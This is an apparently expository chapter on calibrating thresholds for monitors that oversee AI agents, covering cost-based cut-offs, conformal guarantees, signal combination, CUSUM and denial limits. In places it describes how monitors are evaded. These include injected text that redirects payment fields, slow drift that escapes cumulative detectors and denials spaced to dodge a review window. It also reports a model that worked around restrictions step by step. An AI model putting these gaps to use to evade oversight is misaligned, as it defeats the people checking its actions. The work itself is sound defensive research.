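| 0.8 to 1 | 40 | 22 | 55% | 50% |

Only about one in ten actions with a score of 0.7 was harmful, so the score should not be read as a probability of harm. The last column comes from a logistic curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−9.6(s − 0.9))), where s is the score. The constants 9.6 and 0.9 are fitted to make the reviewer's verdicts as likely as possible. The curve gives a probability for every score and makes the estimates less noisy in bands with few cases. With 11 harmful actions in 110, for example, the true frequency could be anywhere from about 5% to 17%. If the relationship isn't S-shaped, the overseer can use isotonic regression,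 which fits a step function that can take any shape as long as it never decreases.

Raw confidence scores can be very far from a model's actual accuracy. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six open-weight models on tasks such as answering factual questions and extracting names from text. The models' average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. Kotte also used a logistic curve to combine several scores into one, and fitted it on examples that were not used to set the threshold. An overseer should also use separate examples for these two steps, because a curve looks better calibrated than it is on the examples used to fit it.

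When harm is rare, a reviewer has to label many actions to find a few harmful ones. At two minutes each, labeling 10,000 actions would take 333 hours. The reviewer could instead label all 500 actions that scored 0.4 or more and a random tenth of the rest, counting each action in that tenth ten times. This would take about 48 hours, but the random tenth would contain only about one harmful action, so the estimate for low scores would be very rough.

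### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a system should pass a case on instead of deciding it. Suppose a check costs c and always catches the error, and an error that gets through costs H. If the probability of error is p, letting the action proceed costs pH on average, and checking it costs c either way. Checking is cheaper when pH > c, which means

p > c/H.

If a check takes two minutes and a harmful action takes five hours to put right, a check is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 2/300, or 0.67%. That is a score of about 0.38 on the fitted curve. With the threshold rounded to 0.4, the overseer would check 500 actions a week and catch 40 of the 50 harmful ones, spending about 17 hours to save 200. Given these times, even a 1% chance of error is a reason to stop and check, though most people would probably not think of it as one.

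Chow's rule also applies to a classifier that can give either of two answers or pass the case on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which a wrong answer costs 1 and passing the case on costs 0.2. The classifier should answer yes if the probability of yes is above 0.8, answer no if it is below 0.2, and pass on everything in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision, so the probabilities need to be accurate only near the cut-offs. That is still difficult for an overseer of agents, because a cut-off of 0.67% lies among the low scores, where harmful examples are scarcest.

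Both costs can vary between actions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the cost of passing on a case x as c(x), so it can differ from case to case. If only a database specialist can check a certain command, and the check takes 20 minutes, the cut-off for that command rises to 6.7%. Differences in harm can change the cut-off even more. A two-minute check before deleting the 2,000-hour thesis is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.0017%. No realistic calibration set could confirm a probability that low, so the overseer should check every such deletion. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and describes a system as badly built if its operators can't change the threshold when the stakes change.

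The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. It describes a way to choose a threshold without probabilities, by computing each candidate's total cost on labelled cases and keeping the one with the lowest total. A variant caps the share of cases passed on, for overseers with limited reviewer time. *Removable Defects* cites a 2016 result by Cortes and colleagues showing that when the system making the decisions is restricted in what it can learn, the best rule for passing cases on may not be any threshold on that system's own confidence. This is a reason to compute the signal with a separate monitor.

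### Risk and coverage

An overseer may prefer to see what each threshold would do before assigning any costs. Selective prediction provides a way to do this. The system decides only the cases it is confident about and passes on the rest. Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener developed its theory in 2010 around the trade-off between coverage, the share of cases the system decides, and risk, the error rate among those cases. Moving the threshold traces a curve of risk against coverage. For the labelled week, four points on the curve are:

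| Check actions scoring at least | Checks a week | Coverage | Harmful actions let through | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,000 | 80% | 4 of 8,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.4 | 500 | 95% | 10 of 9,500 | 0.11% |
| 0.6 | 150 | 98.5% | 17 of 9,850 | 0.17% |
| 0.8 | 40 | 99.6% | 28 of 9,960 | 0.28% |

An overseer can choose a threshold from the curve by setting a ceiling on risk and taking the point with the highest coverage within it. A ceiling of 0.2% gives a threshold of 0.6. With a ceiling of 0.5% or more, the overseer wouldn't need a trigger, because letting everything through carries a risk of 0.5%.

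Another way to choose a threshold is to count how many more harmful actions the next batch of checks would catch. Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 adds 350 checks and catches seven more harmful actions, or one for every 50 checks. The change is worth making if a harmful action costs more than 50 checks. This is Chow's rule again, because actions scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 have a 2% chance of being harmful. The physics paper *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates Chow's general result. On a plot of errors against cases passed on, both as shares of all cases, the steepness of the curve at any point equals the probability cut-off that produces it.

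Models' risk (the share of their answers that are wrong) should be compared at the same coverage (the share of questions they answer). Zhang and colleagues compare a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model answers 0.05% of all questions wrongly, and the second 8%. But the second might also be right 99% of the time if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

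They also found that a model trained to abstain settles at one level of coverage, and that retraining it with different rewards for abstaining barely changed that level. Keeping the threshold outside the model lets an overseer adjust it whenever the costs change.

### Cut-offs for three responses

Chow's rule covers a choice between letting an action proceed and checking it. With a middle response available as well as an override, the overseer can compare the average cost of all three. Suppose unchecked harm costs 100. The middle response, such as a question to the user, costs 1 and leaves 20% of the harm, because some users will approve a bad action. An override costs 9 in lost work and prevents all the harm. If the probability of harm is p, the average costs are:

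- allow: 100p
- middle response: 1 + 20p
- override: 9

The middle response has a lower expected cost than allowing when 1 + 20p < 100p, which means p > 1/80 (1.25%). The override has a lower expected cost than the middle response when 9 < 1 + 20p, which means p > 8/20 (40%). Without a middle response, the only threshold is p = 9%, where 100p = 9.

With these figures, a state is borderline when the probability of harm is between 1.25% and 40%. The middle response saves the most at 9%, where its expected cost is 2.8 and the expected cost of either other response is 9.

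With the single cut-off, the overseer would override the 150 actions in the labelled week that scored 0.6 or more. Those overrides would cost 1,350 and the 17 harmful actions let through would cost 1,700, for a total of 3,050. With three responses, the overseer would override only the 40 highest-scoring actions and use the middle response on the 460 that scored from 0.4 to 0.8.

| | Two responses | Three responses |
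|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions let through | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| Middle responses | none | 460 |
| Harm left after middle responses | none | 360 |
| Overrides | 1,350 | 360 |
| Total | 3,050 | 2,180 |

Of the 460 middle responses, 442 would be false alarms, and the overseer would still come out ahead.

A middle response isn't always worth having. Let H be the cost of unchecked harm, m the cost of the middle response, r the share of harm it leaves, and v the cost of an override. The middle band then runs from m/((1 − r)H) to (v − m)/(rH). To find out whether the band exists, consider the probability at which allowing and overriding cost the same, v/H. Both cost v there, while the middle response costs m + rv. The band exists only if the middle response is cheaper at that point, which means

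m < (1 − r)v.

The band exists only if the middle response costs less than an override's cost multiplied by the share of harm the middle response prevents. In the example, 1 is well below 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. This condition doesn't depend on the size of the harm. If the harm were ten times larger, both cut-offs would be a tenth as high, at 0.125% and 4%, but the band would still exist.

The band shrinks as the middle response prevents less harm:

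| Harm left by the middle response | Middle response from | Override from |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.09% | never |
| 20% | 1.25% | 40% |
| 50% | 2% | 16% |
| 80% | 5% | 10% |
| 90% | never | 9% |

The last row fits a case like the agent sending out customer records, where most of the harm happens before anyone answers a question.

The upper cut-off moves much more than the lower one, so overestimating how much harm a middle response prevents mostly leads to overriding too rarely. Suppose the overseer believes that asking the user a question leaves 20% of the harm when it actually leaves 50%. At a 30% chance of harm, the overseer would ask, at an average cost of 16, even though an override would cost 9. Before relying on a high upper cut-off, an overseer should measure how often users who receive the question stop a harmful action. Anthropic found that users accept 93% of permission prompts,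 which is a reason not to assume that they usually stop harmful actions.

### Adding a statistical guarantee

All these calculations treat the frequencies in the calibration set as the true ones. A threshold that let through harmful actions at a rate of 0.17% in one week could have a true rate above 0.2%. The risk of error grows when the overseer tries several thresholds and keeps the one that looks best. A statistical guarantee accounts for both problems but requires a more cautious threshold.

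Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a rule based on confidence intervals. They apply it to question answering, but it works the same way for actions:

1. Choose a target error rate α, and a small probability δ of missing it that the overseer can accept.
2. Fix a list of K candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
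3. For each candidate, count the labelled cases it would let through, n, and the errors among them, k.
4. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate. The exact version, the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the rate at which k or fewer errors in n cases would have a probability of only δ/K.
5. Among the candidates whose bound is no higher than α, use the one that lets the most cases through. If there are none, report that the target is unattainable.

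Each bound has at most a δ/K chance of being too low, so the chance that any of the K bounds is too low is at most δ. With α at 0.2% and δ at 5%, the labelled week gives these bounds:

| Threshold | Observed risk | Bound if it were the only candidate | Bound with four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 0.11% | 0.14% |
| 0.4 | 0.11% | 0.18% | 0.21% |
| 0.6 | 0.17% | 0.26% | 0.29% |
| 0.8 | 0.28% | 0.39% | 0.43% |

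Based on the observed risk alone, a threshold of 0.6 would have been acceptable, with 150 checks a week. The rule allows a threshold of only 0.2, which means 2,000 checks a week, because the bound at 0.4 is just above the target.

Testing the candidates in a fixed order avoids most of this extra work. Kotte starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. A mistake is then possible only if the test wrongly passes the first threshold that is too risky, so δ doesn't need to be divided by K. In the example, 0.2 and 0.4 pass and 0.6 fails, so the overseer can use 0.4 and make 500 checks.

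Dong and Shinnou also use the full δ in their experiments, arguing that risk changes almost steadily with the threshold. But their published algorithm treats every calibration score as a candidate threshold and keeps going after a failure, so their proof doesn't strictly cover it.

The simpler Hoeffding bound adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed rate. For 9,500 actions, that is 1.26 percentage points, six times the target, so the bound is too loose for errors this rare.

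Dong and Shinnou tested the rule on seven language models, with semantic entropy as the score and 100 random splits of the data into calibration and test sets. Qwen2.5-14B got 16.8% of commonsense questions wrong. With a 5% target and the exact bound, it answered 66.1% of the questions and got 4.4% of those wrong. Vicuna-13B got 34.7% wrong. The rule found no acceptable threshold for it in 86 of the 100 splits, and in the other 14 its error rate averaged 5.5%, above the target.

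That result is consistent with the guarantee, which is only that the rule will probably either find no threshold or find a valid one. The guarantee doesn't imply that a threshold is probably valid once the rule has found one. If the rule nearly always finds nothing, the few thresholds it does find may come mostly from calibration sets that happened to contain too few errors. An overseer who redraws the calibration set until the rule finds a threshold would be selecting for such sets.

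Some targets require a lot of checking however good the method is. If the overall error rate μ is above the target α, the system must send at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of cases for checking, even if every case it sends would have been an error. In Kotte's example, a model with a 42% error rate and a 10% target has to send at least 35.6%. In the running example, with μ at 0.5% and α at 0.2%, the minimum is about 30 actions a week. The gap between 30 and 500 exists mainly because the monitor ranks actions imperfectly, so a better signal could save far more work than a tighter bound.

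### Conformal prediction and robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction offers a different kind of guarantee. It produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, used it to decide when a robot should ask a person what to do. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

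1. A language model writes four possible next steps and labels them A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each letter a probability.
2. People label the correct option in 400 calibration scenarios. Each scenario gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct option, so a high score means that the model did badly.
3. The system sorts the 400 scores. For a target of 85%, it takes the one in position 0.85 × 401, rounded up to 341, and calls it q.
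4. In a new scenario, it keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.
5. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

Suppose q is 0.7, so the system keeps options with a probability of 0.3 or more. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.35, both remain and the robot asks. If it gives the plastic bowl 0.8, only that option remains and the robot proceeds without asking.

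The guarantee depends on the new scenario being exchangeable with the 400 calibration scenarios, which means that any order of the 401 would have been equally likely. The new scenario's score is then equally likely to take any of the 401 ranks. It has a 341/401 chance, or 85%, of being among the lowest 341, in which case the correct option stays in the set. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. Ren and colleagues made the setting slightly stricter, so that the target would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn. Labelling 400 scenarios took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks.

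They compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options, most likely first, until the model's own probabilities add up to a set total. They tuned that total to give the same rate of correct plans. The robots' results were:

| | Target | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen tasks, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen tasks, simpler method | | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
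| Kitchen tasks, no help | | 62% | 51% | never |
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, simpler method | | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, no help | | 41% | 38% | never |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans and, across all the experiments, reduced requests for help by 10% to 24%. In the kitchen, however, the robot completed only 76% of tasks. The guarantee covers the choice of plan and assumes that the robot can carry the plan out, that the text given to the model describes the scene correctly, and that the person answers faithfully.

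The method also doesn't limit how often the robot asks for help. When Ren and colleagues replaced the language model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards options D and E, the system still met the 85% target, but it had to ask for help 86% of the time.

A more important gap for an overseer of agents is that the 85% is an average over all scenarios, including those in which the robot asks for help. In the kitchen, the robot acted without help in 33% of tasks, and 13% of all plans were wrong. If every wrong plan had been an unassisted one, the robot would have been wrong in about 39% of the cases it decided alone. That is the worst case and probably not what happened, but the guarantee doesn't rule it out. The confidence-interval rule does limit errors among the cases the system decides, so it suits a trigger better.

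Later work applies the single-option rule to chains of language models, where a question passes to the next model unless only one answer remains in the set. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) points out that this leaves open how separate checks at each stage can control the error rate of the whole chain. The same question arises whenever escalation means sending an action to a second reviewer.

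### What the guarantee covers

An overseer has to check which rate a guarantee limits. In *CORA*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) apply conformal risk control, a relative of conformal prediction, to an agent that operates a phone. A model scores the risk of each proposed tap or swipe, and the system executes the action if its score is below a threshold. To set the threshold, they count the harmful actions that a candidate threshold would have let through in n calibration cases, add one, divide by n + 1, and require the result to be at most α.

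They say setting α to 1% means that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. But the formula divides by all proposed actions, not just those the agent executes. If the agent executes only a fifth of its proposals, the same setting allows up to 5% of executed actions to be harmful. The difference would be tiny in the running example, where coverage is 95%, but large for an agent that is usually held back.

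The guarantee also covers only the decision to execute an action or hold it back. If an action is held back, a second model chooses, without a calibrated cut-off, whether to ask the user to confirm it, return it to the agent to reconsider, or abort.

An acceptable average error rate can hide a group of cases in which the trigger always fails. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks in which hidden text in an email or web page changes one field of an agent's command, such as the account that receives a payment. In one test with a 10% limit on errors across all fields, the overall error rate was only 2.9%, but the system let through every attacked field that determined where an action would go. Such fields are rare, so the many harmless fields brought the average down.

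Their remedy is a separate threshold for each type of field, but this requires enough examples of each. Because the formula adds one to the count of errors, the lowest error rate it can certify from n examples is 1/(n + 1), even if none of them are errors. They had 145 to 531 examples of destination fields for each model, enough to certify error rates as low as 0.7% to 0.2%. They never had more than 22 examples of passwords and other credentials, so they had to pool these with other rare types. An overseer who wanted to certify a 0.1% error rate for deletions on a shared server would need at least 999 labelled deletions.

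Even a guarantee for the right group applies only to the average over similar cases. Rahman and colleagues say that they certify rates, "not the safety of an individual tool call". If the guarantee caps the error rate for deletions at 1%, a particular branch deletion could still be almost certain to destroy a colleague's work. These guarantees also no longer hold when new cases differ from the labelled ones, and methods that adjust the threshold during use limit only long-run averages, as Khosravi and Huo (2026) point out in *Conformal Selective Acting*.

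### Whether harm can be priced

Many people would object to this whole approach because it assigns a number to harm. There is no agreed number for a leaked medical record or a lost friendship, and the company choosing it usually doesn't suffer the harm. A precise-looking cut-off such as 1.25% can hide the fact that someone made up the harm value of 100 used to calculate it.

The usual reply is that every threshold implies a judgement about how much review time catching a harmful action is worth. In the labelled week, an overseer who checks actions from 0.6 upwards forgoes 350 further checks that would catch seven harmful actions. At two minutes a check, that is 100 minutes for each harmful action caught. Unless the reviewers have no more time, the overseer is treating catching a harmful action as worth less than 100 minutes of work. Setting a limit on risk instead still implies such a judgement,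 because the limit also determines where the checks stop.

The reply correctly shows that a value for the harm exists, but not that anyone chose it well. A better answer to the objection is that a rough value is often enough. In the labelled week, a threshold of 0.4 is the best of the four for any harm worth between 50 and 250 checks to prevent, or between 100 minutes and about eight hours of a reviewer's time. People who disagree about the exact figure may still agree on the range. For harms where they can't agree on a range, such as the loss of something irreplaceable, the overseer can require a check every time and use the monitor's score only to decide which cases the reviewer sees first.

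## Combining signals over a long task

Each threshold so far applies to one score for one action. But an overseer often has several signals, and an agent may take hundreds of actions to finish a task. Error rates that look acceptable for one signal and one action can change a lot across several signals or many actions.

### Four ways to combine two signals

Suppose a suspicion monitor catches 80% of the actions that need a closer look and wrongly flags 2% of the others, as in the running example. A detector of unusual behaviour catches 60% and wrongly flags 1%. If the two err independently, the week's 10,000 actions fall into four groups:

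| What fires | Need a closer look | Do not need one | Share that need one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 24 | 2 | 92% |
| Monitor only | 16 | 197 | 7.5% |
| Detector only | 6 | 98 | 5.8% |
| Neither | 4 | 9,653 | 0.04% |

An overseer who escalates when either signal fires catches 46 of the 50 actions, with 297 false alarms. Using the monitor alone catches 40, with 199 false alarms. Requiring both signals to fire catches only 24, but with just two false alarms. With three or more signals, the overseer can choose a rule between these extremes, such as escalating when two out of three fire.

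Running the signals in sequence saves computation. The detector uses almost none, so it can check all 10,000 actions a week and pass only the 130 or so it flags to the monitor. If the monitor can only clear flagged actions, the results are the same as requiring both signals to fire, including the 26 misses. The first signal in a sequence therefore needs a low threshold, like the one auto mode's fast filter uses.

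The remaining option is a weighted score. The total starts at ln(0.005/0.995) ≈ −5.3, for the base rate of 0.5%. Each reading then adds the logarithm of how much more common it is among actions that need a closer look than among the rest. A flag from the monitor adds ln(0.8/0.02) ≈ 3.7, and no flag adds ln(0.2/0.98) ≈ −1.6. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)) converts the total to the probability in the last column of the table. Logistic regression can learn the weights from labelled actions, which also accounts for some of the overlap between signals.

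A score like this lets the overseer vary its response. With the cut-offs of 1.25% and 40% from the earlier example, the overseer would override an action when both signals fire, ask a question when only one does, and allow the action when neither does.

### When signals miss the same cases

The table multiplies the error rates, so the share of actions that both signals miss is 20% × 40% = 8%, or four actions. This is correct only if the errors are independent. With the same error rates, the pair could miss all ten of the actions that the monitor misses, if the detector misses them too, or none, if the detector catches them all. An overseer therefore has to run both signals on the same labelled actions to find out how many both miss.

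Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports such a test. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It also ran auto mode's classifier on the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

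If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, but they caught six. Adding a person's review would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. If the testers had instead made the final decision on the 937 commands that the classifier blocked, they would have allowed 800, although people who knew that a classifier had blocked a command would probably check it more carefully. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful.

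Automated signals also overlap in what they miss. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared two detectors on 1,002 runs with planted failures. One predicts each step from earlier ones and adds up the prediction errors, while the other measures how far each step is from normal and keeps no memory. The accumulating detector missed 357 failures and the memoryless one missed 573. They missed 300 of the same failures, compared with about 204 expected if their misses were independent.

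A learned combination of the two detectors caught about 600 failures, fewer than the 645 the accumulating detector caught alone. But the combination didn't do badly on any of the datasets, whereas each detector did badly on some. It is therefore a reasonable default for an overseer who doesn't know which signal suits the agent's work, though it may do worse than the best single signal.

Signals that work in different ways are less likely to miss the same cases. On one set of real runs, a language model acting as a judge caught all 21 cases in which the agent's goal had drifted but only 18% of the cases with corrupted information, all of which Dubey's monitor caught.

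Dubey also simulated a sequence in which the monitor decides when to call the judge. With a judge assumed to catch 90% of failures, the sequence kept 82% of the detections that judging every step would give, using 8% of the calls. When he substituted the 55% catch rate he had measured for a real judge, it kept 43%. The sequence still saved calls, but an overseer who had relied on the assumed rate would have expected it to keep nearly twice the share of detections.

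### From one action to a whole task

If 200 actions are checked independently, each with a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, the 55% given earlier. Reducing it to 5% would require a rate of 0.026% per action, about a sixteenth as high.

The average is 0.8 false alarms per task whether or not the errors are independent, but independence affects how they are spread across tasks. Suppose false alarms occur only in one task in 20, where the project uses an unusual tool that the monitor keeps flagging. Then 95% of tasks have none, and the rest average 16 each, which would make the agent unusable for the few users affected. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions include a denial, and some of those denials are presumably correct. Either most of Gusto's sessions have far fewer than 200 checked actions or the denials cluster.

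A long task also gives the monitor more chances to catch a problem. If it catches 30% of bad steps and a task has five, it catches at least one with probability 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%, assuming independent errors. But the five steps often have a common cause, such as a remark that the monitor misreads as consent. If it misreads the remark every time, the chance stays at 30%. In a less extreme case, the monitor catches 80% of bad steps in a third of tasks and 5% in the rest. It still catches 30% of bad steps on average, but it catches at least one of the five in only 48% of tasks.

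Catching one bad step may also come too late to prevent harm. Even with independent errors, the chance of catching at least one of the first two bad steps is 51%, so the 83% chance of catching at least one over the whole task is little help if the second step deletes the data. Trębacz and colleagues tested Auto-review on a benchmark of hard cases and counted a run as caught if Auto-review would have denied any of its actions. By that measure, it caught 96.1% of runs, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the denials would have come before the harm.

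### Adding up weak evidence

A trigger that judges each action separately discards evidence that falls just short of the threshold. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps it. After each action the trigger computes

S(new) = max(0, S(old) + x − k),

where x is the suspicion score and k is an allowance set a little above the usual score. It escalates when S reaches a threshold h. In this invented example, k is 0.3 and h is 0.8:

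| Action | Score x | Sum S |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the project's tests | 0.1 | 0 |
| Retries a login that failed | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Reads the error message | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Edits a project file | 0.1 | 0 |
| Lists the folders where other logins might be | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Searches settings files for a password | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Opens a colleague's settings file | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Copies a login from it into a script | 0.5 | 0.7 |
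| Prepares to run the script | 0.5 | 0.9: escalate |

A threshold of 0.6 on single actions would never have fired. The reset at zero prevents low scores early in a task from offsetting higher scores later. Without the reset, 100 ordinary actions scoring 0.1 would take the sum to −20, and the agent could then take 100 actions scoring 0.5 before the sum returned to zero.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) defines the standard version, which replaces x − k with a log-likelihood ratio, the same quantity that the weighted score sums. In the labelled week from the cost example, scores of 0.4 to 0.6 made up 14% of harmful actions and 3.4% of harmless ones, so each such score adds ln(14/3.4) ≈ 1.4. A score below 0.2 subtracts about 2.3. Using these values assumes that a run that has gone wrong produces scores like those of harmful actions.

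*Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that analyses of CUSUM with inaccurate settings generally assume that the sum rises once the problem starts. This assumption fails if a bad run's scores average 0.25, just under the allowance, because the sum then keeps falling back to zero and reaches the threshold only by chance. Dubey found that slow goal drift escaped every monitor that relied on how surprising each step was.

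Textbook formulas for choosing h often assume that scores are independent, but the scores in a language model's run depend on what came before, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Dubey instead ran his monitor on healthy runs, recorded the highest sum in each, and set h so that this sum exceeded it in only a chosen share of runs, such as 5%, which directly controls false alarms per task. He also kept separate sums for the agent's text, its token probabilities and its actions, and escalated based on the highest one, because averaging them would dilute a change that affected only one.

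A detector that accumulates evidence across steps needs time to work. Dubey's caught 40 percentage points more failures than a memoryless detector when at least nine steps remained after the failure began, but only nine points more when three or fewer remained. On another group's recorded runs, where 61% of failures ended within three steps, Dubey's detector caught 4.8% of all failures at a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. An overseer should therefore also keep a threshold on single actions.

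Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, measured the same trade-off in conversations where a user gradually leads a chatbot towards harmful content. Removing CUSUM from their system raised false alarms from 7.9% to 13.8% of harmless conversations, but warnings came earlier, 1.49 turns before the chatbot complied instead of 1.11. When the sum enters the borderline range just below the threshold, the system simulates how the conversation might continue with hostile and with harmless messages, and raises the alarm early if the outcomes differ enough. Without this simulation, warnings came only 0.53 turns before the chatbot complied.

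Because a CUSUM restarts at zero, it will raise a false alarm if the run is long enough. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) describes a way to limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets a fraction λ of it on each score W, which is at least −1 and averages no more than zero while the system behaves as expected. Each bet multiplies the money by 1 + λW. As long as the system behaves as expected, the money doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. For a 5% limit, the alarm goes off at 20 units. With λ at 0.5, eight scores of 1 in a row would trigger it. A long stretch of normal behavior can use up the money and delay a later alarm, so the monitor can open new betting accounts during the run.

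### Limits on repeated denials

Claude Code and Codex use simpler rules that count how often their reviewers deny an action. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode ends the process after three denials in a row or 20 in a session if there is no user to take over. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that Codex interrupts the current turn (its work on one user request) after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Any outcome other than a denial resets the consecutive count.

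One false denial makes another more likely, because the agent often tries something similar next. If false denials were independent and each action had a 0.4% chance of one, the chance of three in a row over 200 actions would be about one in 80,000. If each retry after a false denial instead has a 50% chance of another, the chance is about 18%. Three denials in a row are therefore good evidence that the agent and the reviewer are stuck, but weaker evidence that the agent is doing something wrong. Asking the user is a sensible response in either case.

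Auto mode's fixed limit of 20 denials eventually stops any session that runs long enough. If the only denials are false alarms, at a rate of 0.4%, this happens after about 5,000 checked actions. Codex avoids this by counting denials only within a window of 50 reviews, but an agent denied on every sixth review would never trigger either of Codex's limits. Auto mode would stop the same agent after 120 reviews, so the fixed limit is safer for an agent that keeps testing a boundary in between ordinary actions.

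### Policies that depend on earlier actions

A running sum can still miss harm that is spread thinly. The secretary agent that forwards an unpublished manuscript half a dozen times may send hundreds of harmless messages in between, and the sum returns to zero each time. A rule that counts the forwards would catch the pattern.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose a general form for such rules. Each policy takes the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed action and a record shared among agents, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for the probability that the action breaks the policy. Their examples include:

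- An agent may not access personal data unless a privacy check appears earlier in the run.
- Sending data outside the organisation scores the highest sensitivity of anything the agent has read, divided by the top of the scale. After reading a file rated 3 out of 5, any external email scores 0.6.
- An agent that has read one side's confidential data may not contact the other side. This needs the shared record, because two agents can break the rule together when neither does so alone.
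- The score rises steadily with the number of steps, reaching 1 at a set maximum.

The system can keep a few running values, such as the highest sensitivity so far and whether anyone has given approval, instead of rereading the whole run each time.

The proposal combines the policies' scores as v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)… and uses v to decide whether to let the action pass, steer the agent (for example, by adding a reminder or requesting approval) or block the action. Kaptein and colleagues call v the probability that the action breaks at least one policy, but the formula is exact only if the policies are independent. Ten policies that each return 5% give v ≈ 40%, but if the same unfamiliar recipient caused all ten scores, the true probability could be as low as 5%. Under the earlier cut-offs, the overseer would then override the action when it should only have asked a question. Kaptein and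 colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can add up to a block, and that the implementation they describe produces severity ratings rather than calibrated probabilities. All three are affiliated with the company that develops the implementation, and the paper reports no experiments.

Policies like these cover only sequences that someone has anticipated. A language model that reads the whole run can look for others. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use, a model built for long tasks sometimes worked around restrictions through steps that could each look acceptable. OpenAI paused access, then built a monitor that reviews the sequence as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if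 the alarm was false.

OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, and it restored limited access. The post gives no catch rate or false alarm rate, and OpenAI had designed the safeguards around the same kind of incidents. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately conservative and is still tuning it to reduce interruptions.

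Auto mode reviews sequences of actions in one situation, when an agent delegates work to a second agent. The classifier examines the second agent's full list of actions before that agent returns its results, and adds a warning if it finds a problem.

### When to lower oversight again

If the same threshold both raises and lowers oversight, the trigger can switch back and forth. Suppose that after the alarm at 0.9 in the worked sequence, the agent's actions alternate between scores of 0.1 and 0.5. The sum would alternate between 0.7 and 0.9, and with a single threshold of 0.8, oversight would change after every action. Engineers avoid this with hysteresis, which sets a lower threshold for switching off than for switching on. If oversight rises at 0.8 and falls only below 0.2, it stays raised throughout this sequence. Four ordinary actions in a row, each scoring 0.1, would bring the sum from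 0.9 down to 0.1, and oversight would return to normal.

A wider gap makes each false alarm take more of the reviewer's time. If raised oversight means a reviewer spends two minutes checking each of the next 20 actions, a false alarm takes 40 minutes instead of two. The overseer should then require stronger evidence before raising oversight, unless the extra checks are themselves likely to prevent harm.

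Low scores are also weaker evidence of safety while oversight is raised. If the reviewer has blocked the stolen login, the agent can't take the steps that would have followed it, so its next few actions may look harmless only because of the block. It is usually better to lower oversight once the cause is resolved. That happens when the user supplies a fact the agent lacked, when an agent that was close to a limit regains its margin, or when a person reviews the run after a suspicious sequence. The sum can then restart at zero, as it does after each alarm in *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), so that the trigger can catch a second problem in the same run.

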